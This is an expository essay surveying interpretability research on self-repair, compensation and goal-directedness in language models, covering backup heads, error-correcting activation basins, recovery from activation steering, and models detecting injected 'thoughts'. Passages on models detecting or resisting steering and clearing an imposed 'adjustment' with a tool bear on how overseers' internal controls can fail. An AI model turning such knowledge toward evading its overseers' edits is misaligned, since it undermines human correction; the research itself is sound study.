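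The word "generally" allows for networks that can adapt without new weights. An experimenter could swap the effects of "left" and "right" in a maze and let an agent with memory discover the change, or tell a language model that two commands have been swapped. It would be evidence of agency in this sense if the system soon used the swapped actions to reach its old target. An agent that kept using the old actions could still be a controller, but only for the world it was trained in. Editing activations without changing what the actions do does not test this definition, because it disturbs a fixed policy without giving the system a reason to adopt another.

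MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the method requires the experimenter to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and others as ordinary events. The experimenter can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, but the method finds an agent only when they are included.

### Whether any of this is objective

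Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every score reflects how well a system fits the model someone has chosen to describe it.

One of their arguments is that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments such as swapping one piece of cheese for another can rule out some of these descriptions, but there will always be finer ones. The grid-world result, where a narrower goal predicted the agent better than its official one, shows that the problem arises even in toy cases.

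This is a good argument against claiming to have found a network's one true goal. It is a much weaker objection to an experiment that fixes a target in advance and compares the same network with and without an edit, because the same description applies in both conditions. What counts as recovery can still depend on granularity. In McKenzie and colleagues' steering experiment, the second attempt that scored 75 out of 100 is a success if the threshold is 70 and a failure if it is 80. Experimenters can deal with this by reporting results for several thresholds.

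Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases where behaviour provides no evidence about goals. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering is as good a strategy as any, and every possible behaviour has a MEG of 0. They take this to mean that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed toward cheese. A better reading is that MEG is uninformative in this case, just as persistence was undefined in the corner of Lee and McShea's grid. Someone searching for a pin in a room without pins would also score 0. An internal edit might provide the missing evidence. If a network searching for a pin had an internal representation of the pin, changing it to represent a button should change which object ends the search.

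They object to looking inside a network because many different mechanisms can realise the same goal. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks to judge by, neither kind of classifier did better than chance.

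The result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. In a network with two linear layers, doubling all the weights in the first layer and halving all those in the second leaves the output unchanged, so a classifier that sees only raw weights can easily miss what the original and rescaled networks have in common. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor example of a goal, since there is no route to the target and nothing to correct. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the type of classifier could explain the result, but they believe the deeper reason is that goals have no unique signature in the weights.

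Even if they are right about that, multiple realisation is a problem for comparisons across networks. An experimenter who intervenes on one network can find a component, change it and see what follows, whether or not other networks use a similar mechanism. A milder form of the problem arises when a single network has several mechanisms for the same result, because ablating one may then show no effect. Multiple realisation can also mislead an experimenter about what to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings from mice in which neurons tracked progress through a task without representing a specific goal. A search for a "cheese neuron" would have missed these cells, even though a progress signal is close to what control by error requires.

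Some of their other worries concern agents that respond to each other, such as two mice racing for the same cheese, where working out the optimal behaviour quickly becomes intractable. This matters for networks that negotiate or compete, but hardly at all for an agent alone in a maze. They accept that the existing measures can be useful in practice if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

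Their point about goals that lie partly outside the system is harder to answer by intervening. A mouse may learn to find cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. Editing the mouse's brain could show that it seeks yellow things, and seeing it pursue a yellow block of wood would confirm this. The connection between yellow and cheese lies in the mazes where the mouse learned, not in its brain. Experiments on a network have the same limit. They can identify the quantity that the network restores after a disturbance, but the experimenter needs to know the network's surroundings to say what that quantity stands for.

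## Compensation within a single forward pass

A language model often gives the same answer after an experimenter removes a component that helped produce it. This can happen within one forward pass, without any feedback loop, because later layers receive the altered running sum of earlier layers' outputs and may change what they add to it. Researchers call this self-repair. Whether the model detects and corrects damage, as the name suggests, depends on what the later components respond to.

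### Direct and total effects

Suppose a component adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, but removing it lowers that score by only 1. The component's direct effect is 4, the amount it contributes with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is 1, the amount the score falls once later components have responded. The later components have made up the other 3, which is three quarters of the direct effect.

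The final running sum is the sum of what every component has added, so an experimenter can measure one component's direct effect by putting its share through the same last step that turns the whole sum into scores. To measure the total effect, the experimenter removes the component and runs the rest of the network again. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the component's direct effect. In the example, that is −1 − (−4) = 3.

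The total effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, because later components also lose an input they may rely on. A smaller total effect means that something has compensated for the loss.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered self-repair unexpectedly while studying how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", and they measured the model's success by how far its score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John".

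In each layer, several units called attention heads run in parallel, and each brings in information from earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues patched only the direct connection from each head to the output, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They called the three heads that contributed most to the right answer name movers, because these heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. But replacing the output of all three with averages reduced the gap between the two names by only 5%.

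When they repeated the patching on the damaged network, other heads now had a strong direct effect. They called the eight heads with the strongest effect "backup name movers". Before the damage, four of these had already closely resembled name movers, and two others had copied both names equally.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout isn't necessary.

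"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) reports tests of a language model on 1,209 prompts, each to be completed with a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Each test replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with outputs from other prompts and measured every layer's direct effect on the answer's score before and after. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, and the effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads. In late layers, the MLPs, which process one token at a time, often subtract from the leading answer's score, and they subtracted less after the replacement. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the score.

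Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was erratic. For the same head, the network might make up almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. An average such as 70% therefore doesn't mean that the network reliably restores each answer's original score.

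### Where the missing score comes from

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided the compensation into its sources in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. When they removed ten important name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the rest of the network made up for 0.97 points of the lost score. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this by contributing more. Another 0.32 came from heads that normally subtract from the score of the name that earlier heads have copied, and that subtracted less because they had less to act on. The remaining 0.14 came from normalisation.

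Normalisation rescales the running sum to a standard size before the network turns it into scores. Removing a component usually makes the sum smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left in the sum counts for more. Even a tiny change in scale can offset much of the removed contribution. If a component contributes 0.5 to an answer's score of 20, removing it leaves 19.5. Rescaling by a factor of 1.02 raises this to 19.89, which recovers nearly four fifths of the 0.5 lost.

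Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. They had at first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally. Finding that this routine arithmetic explains part of the repair made them suspect that other cases of self-repair are by-products too.

Compensation was also weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removals that each had a direct effect of 0.5. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up 0.55, so the right name ended slightly further ahead than it started. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38. A major reason is that the heads that subtract from the right name normally take away about 1.1 points in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so there is less to undo. If compensation served the goal of answering correctly, we would expect more capable models to be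 at least as good at it. But this is only one task, and larger models may need compensation less.

### What the compensating components respond to

The share of a removed component's effect that a network makes up for doesn't show how the network compensates. For example, three networks might each give the correct answer a score of 10. In each, an early component adds 4 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 1.

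The controller network has a late component that compares the score so far with a target of 10 and adds three quarters of the difference. It makes this correction only once, without a loop. The backup network has a spare component that adds 3 whenever the early component adds nothing. The counterweight network has a late component that always subtracts three quarters of whatever the early component adds. It normally subtracts 3, but subtracts nothing once the early component is removed.

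| Change | Controller | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Remove the early component | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Double the early component | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Take 4 away from other early parts | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Remove the early component and add 4 elsewhere | 10 | 13 | 13 |

Removing the early component leaves a score of 9 in every network, so this experiment can't distinguish error control from redundant parts. The other changes are more informative, and researchers have made some similar ones in real models.

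Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of the seven model families they studied, layers tend to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added, even in an undamaged network. When they varied one layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size, the amount the next layer cancelled grew almost linearly with it. In the earlier formula for an edit passing through a layer, (1 + s) × e, s was often near −1, so the next layer cancelled nearly all of the change. In other directions s was around 0.5, so the next layer amplified the change by half.

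This compensation looks more like a counterweight than a backup that switches on after damage. The comparison is imperfect, because when Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes added something in the same direction. They caution that such extreme edits put the network in states it never normally reaches.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the work of counterweights. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to values between their normal activation and their activation for the paired statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed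 to the right verdict. In most cases, a straight line described the result:

contribution = own part + γ × dose.

The dose is 1 when the neurons have their normal activation, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when they have the activation for the opposite statement. The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 components and was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

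The clearest counterweights worked against the right verdict in the undamaged model. This would be strange for a controller that aimed to score the right verdict as high as possible. On this account, ablation only removes the signal that the counterweights were opposing, rather than triggering the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token, so it's too early to extend this account to all self-repair.

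A controller aiming for moderate confidence would also subtract from a high score, and in the table it responds to doubling exactly as the counterweight does. Reducing the score in another way distinguishes the two, because a controller should compensate for any loss of score.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in GPT-2 small. They first confirmed the original finding. Removing the three name movers reduced the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the change in the backups supported the answer.

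They also looked for other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers, and found 16 at similar depths in the network. They then ranked heads by how much more each one mattered after a removal. A backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when they removed the name movers, but only 40% of the time, no better than chance, when they removed one of the other sets. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to a falling score. Some of the other sets may have carried information that the backups need, but the result is still evidence against a general controller of the answer's score.

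Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis that is closer to error control, in which the running sum is a guess at the final output and each layer reduces the error in that guess. A layer can't compare the guess with the true next token, which isn't available to it, but the sum might contain a sign that some job still needs doing. In support, they report that backup heads start copying names when they receive the running sum that the name movers normally receive. They also found heads that contribute less when an experimenter adds the heads' own output to their input, as if the job were already done. A mark for "done" or "not done" would be a very crude error signal. They note that the loss of some kinds of head doesn't seem to get repaired, and they present the hypothesis as speculative.

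### Error-correcting basins

Researchers have also studied compensation without removing anything, by pushing activations away from their normal values. Small pushes often have little effect on later layers. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) examined how this resistance depends on the direction of the push in six models. They found slightly less resistance along directions with a clear meaning, such as gender or wealth, than along mixtures of two such directions. Their fitted curves imply that a push along an equal mixture has to be about 5% stronger to have the same effect, if the model is equally sensitive to both directions. The resistance therefore depends only slightly on the content of the push.

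Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped these regions of resistance in more detail in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. They turned the arrow through a full circle without changing its length, and passed each version through one or more layers. They then measured how much the layers lengthened the arrow and how far the output moved for each small turn. The second measurement shows where the layers keep nearby activations close together and where they spread them apart.

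The experiment compared natural activations, taken from real documents, with two artificial kinds. Each number in a "shuffled" activation came from a different natural activation. "Gaussian" activations were drawn at random, with the same averages and correlations as natural ones.

The layers usually lengthened natural vectors moderately, but many layers shortened artificial ones. In each of three models, the change in length at the best layer was enough on its own to rank a natural activation above a Gaussian one at least 96% of the time.

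Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations at various depths in Llama 3.1 8B and followed them through the rest of the network to see whether later layers correct them. The activations grew abnormally at first, but their growth gradually approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the layers moving the activations back to more natural states.

This is reasonable evidence of a pull toward natural-looking activations, but not of a pull toward a particular answer. An artificial activation has no original answer to return to, and an activation could grow at a natural rate while encoding the wrong content.

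The second measurement comes closer to the idea of separate targets. Natural activations lay in regions, which Finlayson and colleagues call basins, where changing an activation's direction moved the output relatively little. Between two natural activations there was usually a ridge where the output moved much more, whereas two artificial activations generally shared one region. Because the comparison is relative, a basin could be a place where layers spread activations apart less than they do elsewhere, without bringing them together.

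### Steering from one basin to another

If activations sit in basins, steering may work by pushing them over a ridge into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with a direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of the response, far enough to put its activation in the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations for later tokens also fell in the refusal basin, although the steering had stopped. Those later tokens followed the opening of a refusal, so the text may have kept the model there as much as the basins did.

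They also steered English text toward Chinese. Adding the same amount to every activation can push some too far and others not far enough, so for each activation they chose the strength that would move it to the lowest point of the neighbouring basin.

| Choice of strength, on web text | Next token Chinese | Next token in another script |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all, not tuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Same for all, tuned | 74.8% | 8.2% |
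| Aimed at the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each activation | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language. Aiming at the basin brought a modest improvement over the tuned strength, but that improvement shows that the map predicts what the model will do as well as describing its geometry.

This account explains why weak steering can fail and strong steering can succeed. Later layers may reduce the effect of a weak push, which leaves the activation in its old basin. If a push is strong enough to move the activation over the ridge, the same layers help keep it in the new basin. The network does not need to store the original target for this to happen.

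### How close this is to a marble in a bowl

Finlayson and colleagues describe the process as passive and compare it to a dead trout, whose body can swim upstream in turbulent water because of its shape alone. Their basins are much like hollows in a tray, where a marble rolls back after a small push and settles in a different hollow after a large one. This raises the equilibrium problem again, because a system can return to a state without having a goal.

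Persistence is clearly present, since damage often weakens the answer much less than its direct effect alone would. Plasticity is only partial, because the backup heads' alternative route to "Mary" is short and runs through similar heads that read much the same information.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested a wider range of starting points by corrupting the input instead of the activations. They trained a small network on error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. It could often continue sequences in which they had replaced some of the numbers, and it still got half of its answers right when 40% of the numbers were corrupt. By patching in activations from the clean sequence, they found that the corrupted positions mattered most in the first layer, but the intact positions mattered more a few layers later. The whole sequence follows the same rule, so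 the intact numbers often contain all the information the network needs. Much of this plasticity may therefore come from redundancy in the input. In larger language models, accuracy also fell steadily as Garg and Beck corrupted more of the prompt.

Compensation would look less like a marble settling in a bowl if it followed a changed target. In the sentence about Mary and John, an experimenter could patch the activations that indicate which name is repeated, so that "John" becomes the right answer, and then remove the name mover heads. If compensation worked like a fixed bowl, the remaining heads would still push the answer toward "Mary". If they restored "John" instead, the target would depend on a signal inside the network, as a thermostat's target depends on its setting.

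A spare copy that reads the same signal would also switch to "John", so the switch alone wouldn't establish error control. The experimenter could then remove the name movers and restore the score of "John" to its old level by some other means before the backups act. If the backups respond to an error in the score, they should add almost nothing. If they respond only to the missing name movers, they should contribute as before and push the score above its old level.

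## Recovery while a language model is being steered

In a long answer, a language model that is being steered can write something wrong and then start over. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR) if the model returns to its original task while the steering is still on. Unlike self-repair such as the Hydra effect, this recovery is visible in the text and can use what the model has already written.

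### Steering toward an unrelated subject

McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, each model averaged between 87 and 92 points out of 100.

The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations down into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning such as "culinary terms". The experimenters picked features at random and added one feature's direction at every token of an answer. They left out the 100 features most active in normal answers to the same question, since those might be relevant to it. Where the features had labels, they also left out the more abstract half, because it's hard to tell when an answer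 has drifted toward something like polite refusal.

Weak steering has hardly any effect, and very strong steering produces gibberish. The experimenters therefore set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 points. Few answers scored near 30, because most were either largely on topic or completely derailed.

The judge, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over, with words like "Wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. The ESR rate is the share of all answers in which the model starts over and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Four other models regraded 1,000 of the answers, and any two judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether an answer contained more than one attempt.

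This method misses any recovery without such words. McKenzie and colleagues tried another judge that looked for gradual returns to the topic, but it wasn't reliable. A human reader gave an average score of 3.3 to answers that the judge had given at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. Some of those answers had never left the topic, and others were in another language. It is therefore unknown how often the models recovered without using such words.

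### How often models start over

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers, and about half of those restarts led to a better score. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of theirs, and their ESR rates were all below 1%.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | ESR rate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, all models | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
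| The same, with 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The unsteered row covers 7,892 trials, so steering clearly causes the restarts. The restarts don't depend on sparse autoencoders, since steering with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles gave an ESR rate of 3.6%. That rate is based on only 278 answers, about ten of which recovered.

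McKenzie and colleagues also tried ten strengths, this time using the same strength for every feature. Restarts peaked at 2.7%, at a strength slightly below the usual one, and the ESR rate peaked at 1.0%. A peak in the middle makes sense, because weak steering causes no mistake to correct and strong steering prevents a coherent correction. But each strength had only about 226 answers, so the peaks are roughly six restarts and two recoveries, which is weak evidence of exactly where the peak lies.

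The instruction in the table told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. It made restarts four times as common, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at about half. One could compare this to raising a controller's gain. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the instruction may just make restart phrases more likely.

### Reading the text is enough

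A model could restart because something inside it detects the steering, or because it reads what it has written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers from the steered Llama-3.3-70B and gave them to the same model, with steering off, as the start of its own answer. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the passage. With steering on throughout, it restarted 2–3% of the time on the same questions.

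The unsteered model could respond only to the text, so reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. The comparison with 2–3% is weaker because the experimenters needed long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the steered model had corrected itself early. The steered model's overall rate of 7.4% falls within the unsteered range.

Steering also makes restarts less successful. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The difference is unsurprising because the unsteered model normally answers these questions well.

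### Staying on topic after the restart

The steering continues after a restart, so the answer could easily drift again. If it doesn't, the model may just be continuing its new, on-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues measured this effect using 447 answers where Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. A separate judge scored three kinds of text for relevance.

| Text scored, all written under steering | Average score |
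|---|---|
| An answer from scratch | 8.7 |
| The continuation of a clean on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The clean passage came from an unsteered run and was as long as the corrected part of the original answer. It raised the score by about 22 points, compared with about 46 for the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for just under half of the later recovery. McKenzie and colleagues regard the other 24 points as the main thing to explain.

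Those 24 points may be inflated, because the 447 answers were selected for having recovered, whereas the continuations of clean passages could succeed or fail. Suppose a steered continuation scores 60 half the time and 0 the other half, whichever kind of text precedes it. Comparing only the successful continuations of one kind with all continuations of the other would then show a gap of 30 points, even though both kinds of text help equally. The actual selection was milder, since an answer qualified if its last attempt beat its first by any amount. But about half of all steered restarts failed that test, so the bias could still be large. An experimenter could remove it by cutting each answer just after the restart phrase, generating several new continuations under steering, and scoring all of them.

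Two smaller problems may also have favoured the model's own corrections. A clean passage as long as the whole corrected answer may have already answered the question, leaving the continuation little to add. The experimenters also used a setting that makes words less likely once they have appeared. If they kept it on for this test, it would have discouraged more talk of body positions after a long digression about them, but more talk of probability after a clean passage about probability.

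If some of the remainder survives better controls, it could come from the wording of the correction or from something not visible in the text. A language model usually stores the activations it computed for earlier tokens and reuses them rather than recomputing them. These activations normally depend only on the text and the weights, but steering also leaves traces in them.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, isolated such traces. They had each of seven models write about two "zones" with meaningless names while steering was off. The model then processed the same text again while they added a positive or negative emotional direction only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of the seven models, the steering reliably moved the choice toward positively steered zones and away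 from negatively steered ones, though the words were the same.

The same method would work for ESR. An experimenter could have the model process its corrected text again without steering, then continue under steering. If the text kept its advantage over a clean passage, the wording would explain the advantage, and if the advantage disappeared, the stored activations would explain it.

### The written answer as a feedback loop

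Text alone can cause a restart, which is evidence against a special internal monitor but not against control by error. A thermostat corrects errors by sensing the temperature of the room, without monitoring its own wiring. Similarly, in the loop through the text, a model that restarts after off-topic text is responding to a mismatch between the question and its answer so far. The lack of restarts in unsteered answers also fits this account, because there was no mismatch to correct.

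The low rate of restarts is harder to reconcile with control by error. Llama-3.3-70B's first attempts averaged 26 points. If good answers score about 90 and derailed ones about 0, around 70% of first attempts derailed, and the model restarted in only about one in ten of those. Steering might partly explain this, because it also affects how the model processes the question and the answer so far. Feedback can't correct an error in its own measurement, as with the controller that had a false reading. But the unsteered model didn't have this problem, and it restarted in at most 13.5% of cases. It may have returned to the topic in other cases without saying so, which would be better control than an apology, but the judge didn't count that.

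It's also unclear whether restarts under steering correct anything. Ignoring ties, second attempts beat first attempts roughly half the time, as we would expect if they were just another draw from the same mixture of good and bad answers. By Lee and McShea's formula, with chance set at one half, the persistence of these restarts would be close to 0. Comparing second attempts with fresh steered answers to the same question would give a better baseline.

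Even random second attempts could be a weak form of control, like the random turns of *E. coli*. A model that restarts mainly after bad attempts would improve its answers on average, even without information about which direction to correct in.

The restart phrases could also be imitation. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction, such as an answer about fractions that switches to Roman aqueducts, followed by an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. They trained the model only on the part from the admission onward, so that it wouldn't learn to digress. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't change.

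A model can therefore learn to say "wait, that's not right" more often without getting better at correcting its mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B may have picked up the habit from human writing in a similar way. But a habit learned by imitation can still be control by error if the restart depends on the mistake and the new attempt depends on the question. In the fine-tuned model, the additional restarts helped about as often as the earlier ones, so more answers improved overall. McKenzie and colleagues tried only one training method and didn't steer the model during training. Steering it then might have taught it to correct itself more effectively.

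### Signals that bypass the text

The text is enough to cause a restart, but a steered model might also use an internal signal. McKenzie and colleagues looked for one by pairing normal answers with the right questions and then with the wrong ones, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Setting all 26 to zero cut restarts by a quarter, while removing random features that were about equally active did not.

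These features therefore contribute to restarts, but their role is unclear. Only about half of them were clearly more active for off-topic text, and some were clearly less active. On 20 new questions, removing the whole set reduced recoveries from 12 to 9 in about 239 answers, but there were too few recoveries to establish a difference. In 146 recoveries, the features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that needed no correction, and their activity began to fall before the restart. An error signal might behave this way, but so might features that only respond to the kind of text the model is writing. A better test would be to set the features to their off-topic levels during a good answer and see whether the model restarts.

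Other researchers ask models directly whether someone has edited their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that an experimenter might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the direction for a word such as "dust" to the model's activations. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

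Lindsey counted a detection only if the model reported it before saying the injected word, to rule out cases where the model had read the word in its own output. This rule excludes one answer in which the model denied detecting anything, referred to "my typical amphitheaters", stopped because the phrase was odd, and then correctly named amphitheaters. The answer fails as introspection, but it is a good example of feedback because the model's own output prompted the correction.

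Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to finding a comparator. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and then asked about it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When the experimenter also injected the direction for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to answer that the word was intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's response must depend partly on those earlier activations. They seem to record what the model was going to output, and editing them can hide a real mismatch with the text.

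Yes-or-no questions about injections need careful controls. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B appeared to detect injections with up to 97% accuracy. But the same injections increased its tendency to say yes just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. A harder task gave better evidence. When the experimenters injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model identified that sentence up to 88% of the time.

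Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added the option of answering "none" and read the answer from the model's first output token, before it had written anything it could read back. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position 44–66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. In each model, one group of attention heads affected whether it reported an injection, and one or two other groups helped select the position. So even fairly small models carry some internal information about an edit.

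A steered model may be able to detect that it was edited without being able to identify the edit. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two much larger open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Some of its reports probably reflect a tendency to say yes, since in one setting it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, but it reported injections more often than that. A signal that something is unusual could prompt the model to restart its answer, but it would have to work out from the question how to correct it.

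*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected directions to features that respond to many different directions and suppress a default answer of "no". Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, detected injections reliably only after training on pairs of better and worse answers; training it to imitate good answers wasn't enough. McKenzie and colleagues also used imitation for their fine-tuning, which might be why it produced more restarts but not better ones.

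Prompts also affect how well models detect earlier injections. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that giving Llama-70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document helped Qwen-72B.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that a process merely reacting to an unusual state would produce the same reports as one that represents the state as the model's own. This is a serious problem for claims about introspection. Control by error can work without such a representation, but the error signal must change what the system does.

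In Rivera and Africa's *Steering Awareness* (2025), learning to detect steering did not help models resist it. They fine-tuned seven models to report steering, and the best detected it 95.5% of the time with no false alarms. They then steered five of these models toward wrong answers to factual questions. Each gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than it had when steered before the training. Part of the reason is that strong steering often reduced the original models to gibberish, which doesn't count as the intended answer, while the trained models stayed fluent.

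Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment", which was in fact emotional steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and 21% under steering half as strong, but on only about 7% under steering in random directions. This is closer to negative feedback, because the model used the tool more when the negative steering was stronger, and the tool removed the steering. It needn't involve an internal error signal, though. The model could be responding to its own gloomy text, or negative steering might directly make a word like "reset" more likely.

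### Whether larger models resist more

Llama-3.3-70B was the largest model McKenzie and colleagues tested, and the only one that restarted often. The instruction to get back on track also had larger effects in larger models. These results suggest a trend with size, but only one model had more than 27 billion parameters. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B about 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48–62% in the others, which left it more layers to process the disturbance. They chose this layer partly because the recoveries there were clearer, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias.

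How hard a model is to push off course is a separate question from how well it recovers once it is off course. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength until the models' first attempts were about equally bad, so their results concern recovery. Most other work on model size concerns resistance to steering.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) steered models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters toward or away from refusing harmful requests. Steering had less effect on the larger models, and the researchers suggest that the additional computation in those models overwhelms it. Their fitted curve gives peak effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08, so nearly all of the decline comes between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so its close match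 to the data means little.

Other results point the opposite way or show no trend. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering became about 3.4 times as effective as Pythia models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with little change after 2.8 billion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports no detectable trend among Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, and a clear effect in all five models between 24 and 72 billion. The effect was five times as large in Gemma-2-27B as in Llama-70B, but larger in Qwen2.5-72B than in Mistral-24B. Differences between model families could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

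A model can also be hard to steer without correcting anything. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The post suggests that this may be mostly because larger models store such facts more redundantly, across more layers. If so, their resistance is like that of the toy agent with a spare copy of its first number, and a model could become much harder to steer without becoming any better at recovering.

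## Changing a planned rhyme in a language model

Researchers can use a pronouncing dictionary to check whether two lines rhyme, whereas deciding whether a steered answer has returned to its topic requires a judge. This makes the rhyming couplet the clearest case in language of a target that can be reached by several routes. The first line sets the target sound. A model can reach it with various final words, and can lead up to each word in many ways.

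A language model could write a rhyming line by producing plausible text and finding a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or by choosing the last word before starting the line and then writing toward it.

### Rabbit, habit and green

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for this kind of planning in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They analyzed the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features much as a sparse autoencoder does. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

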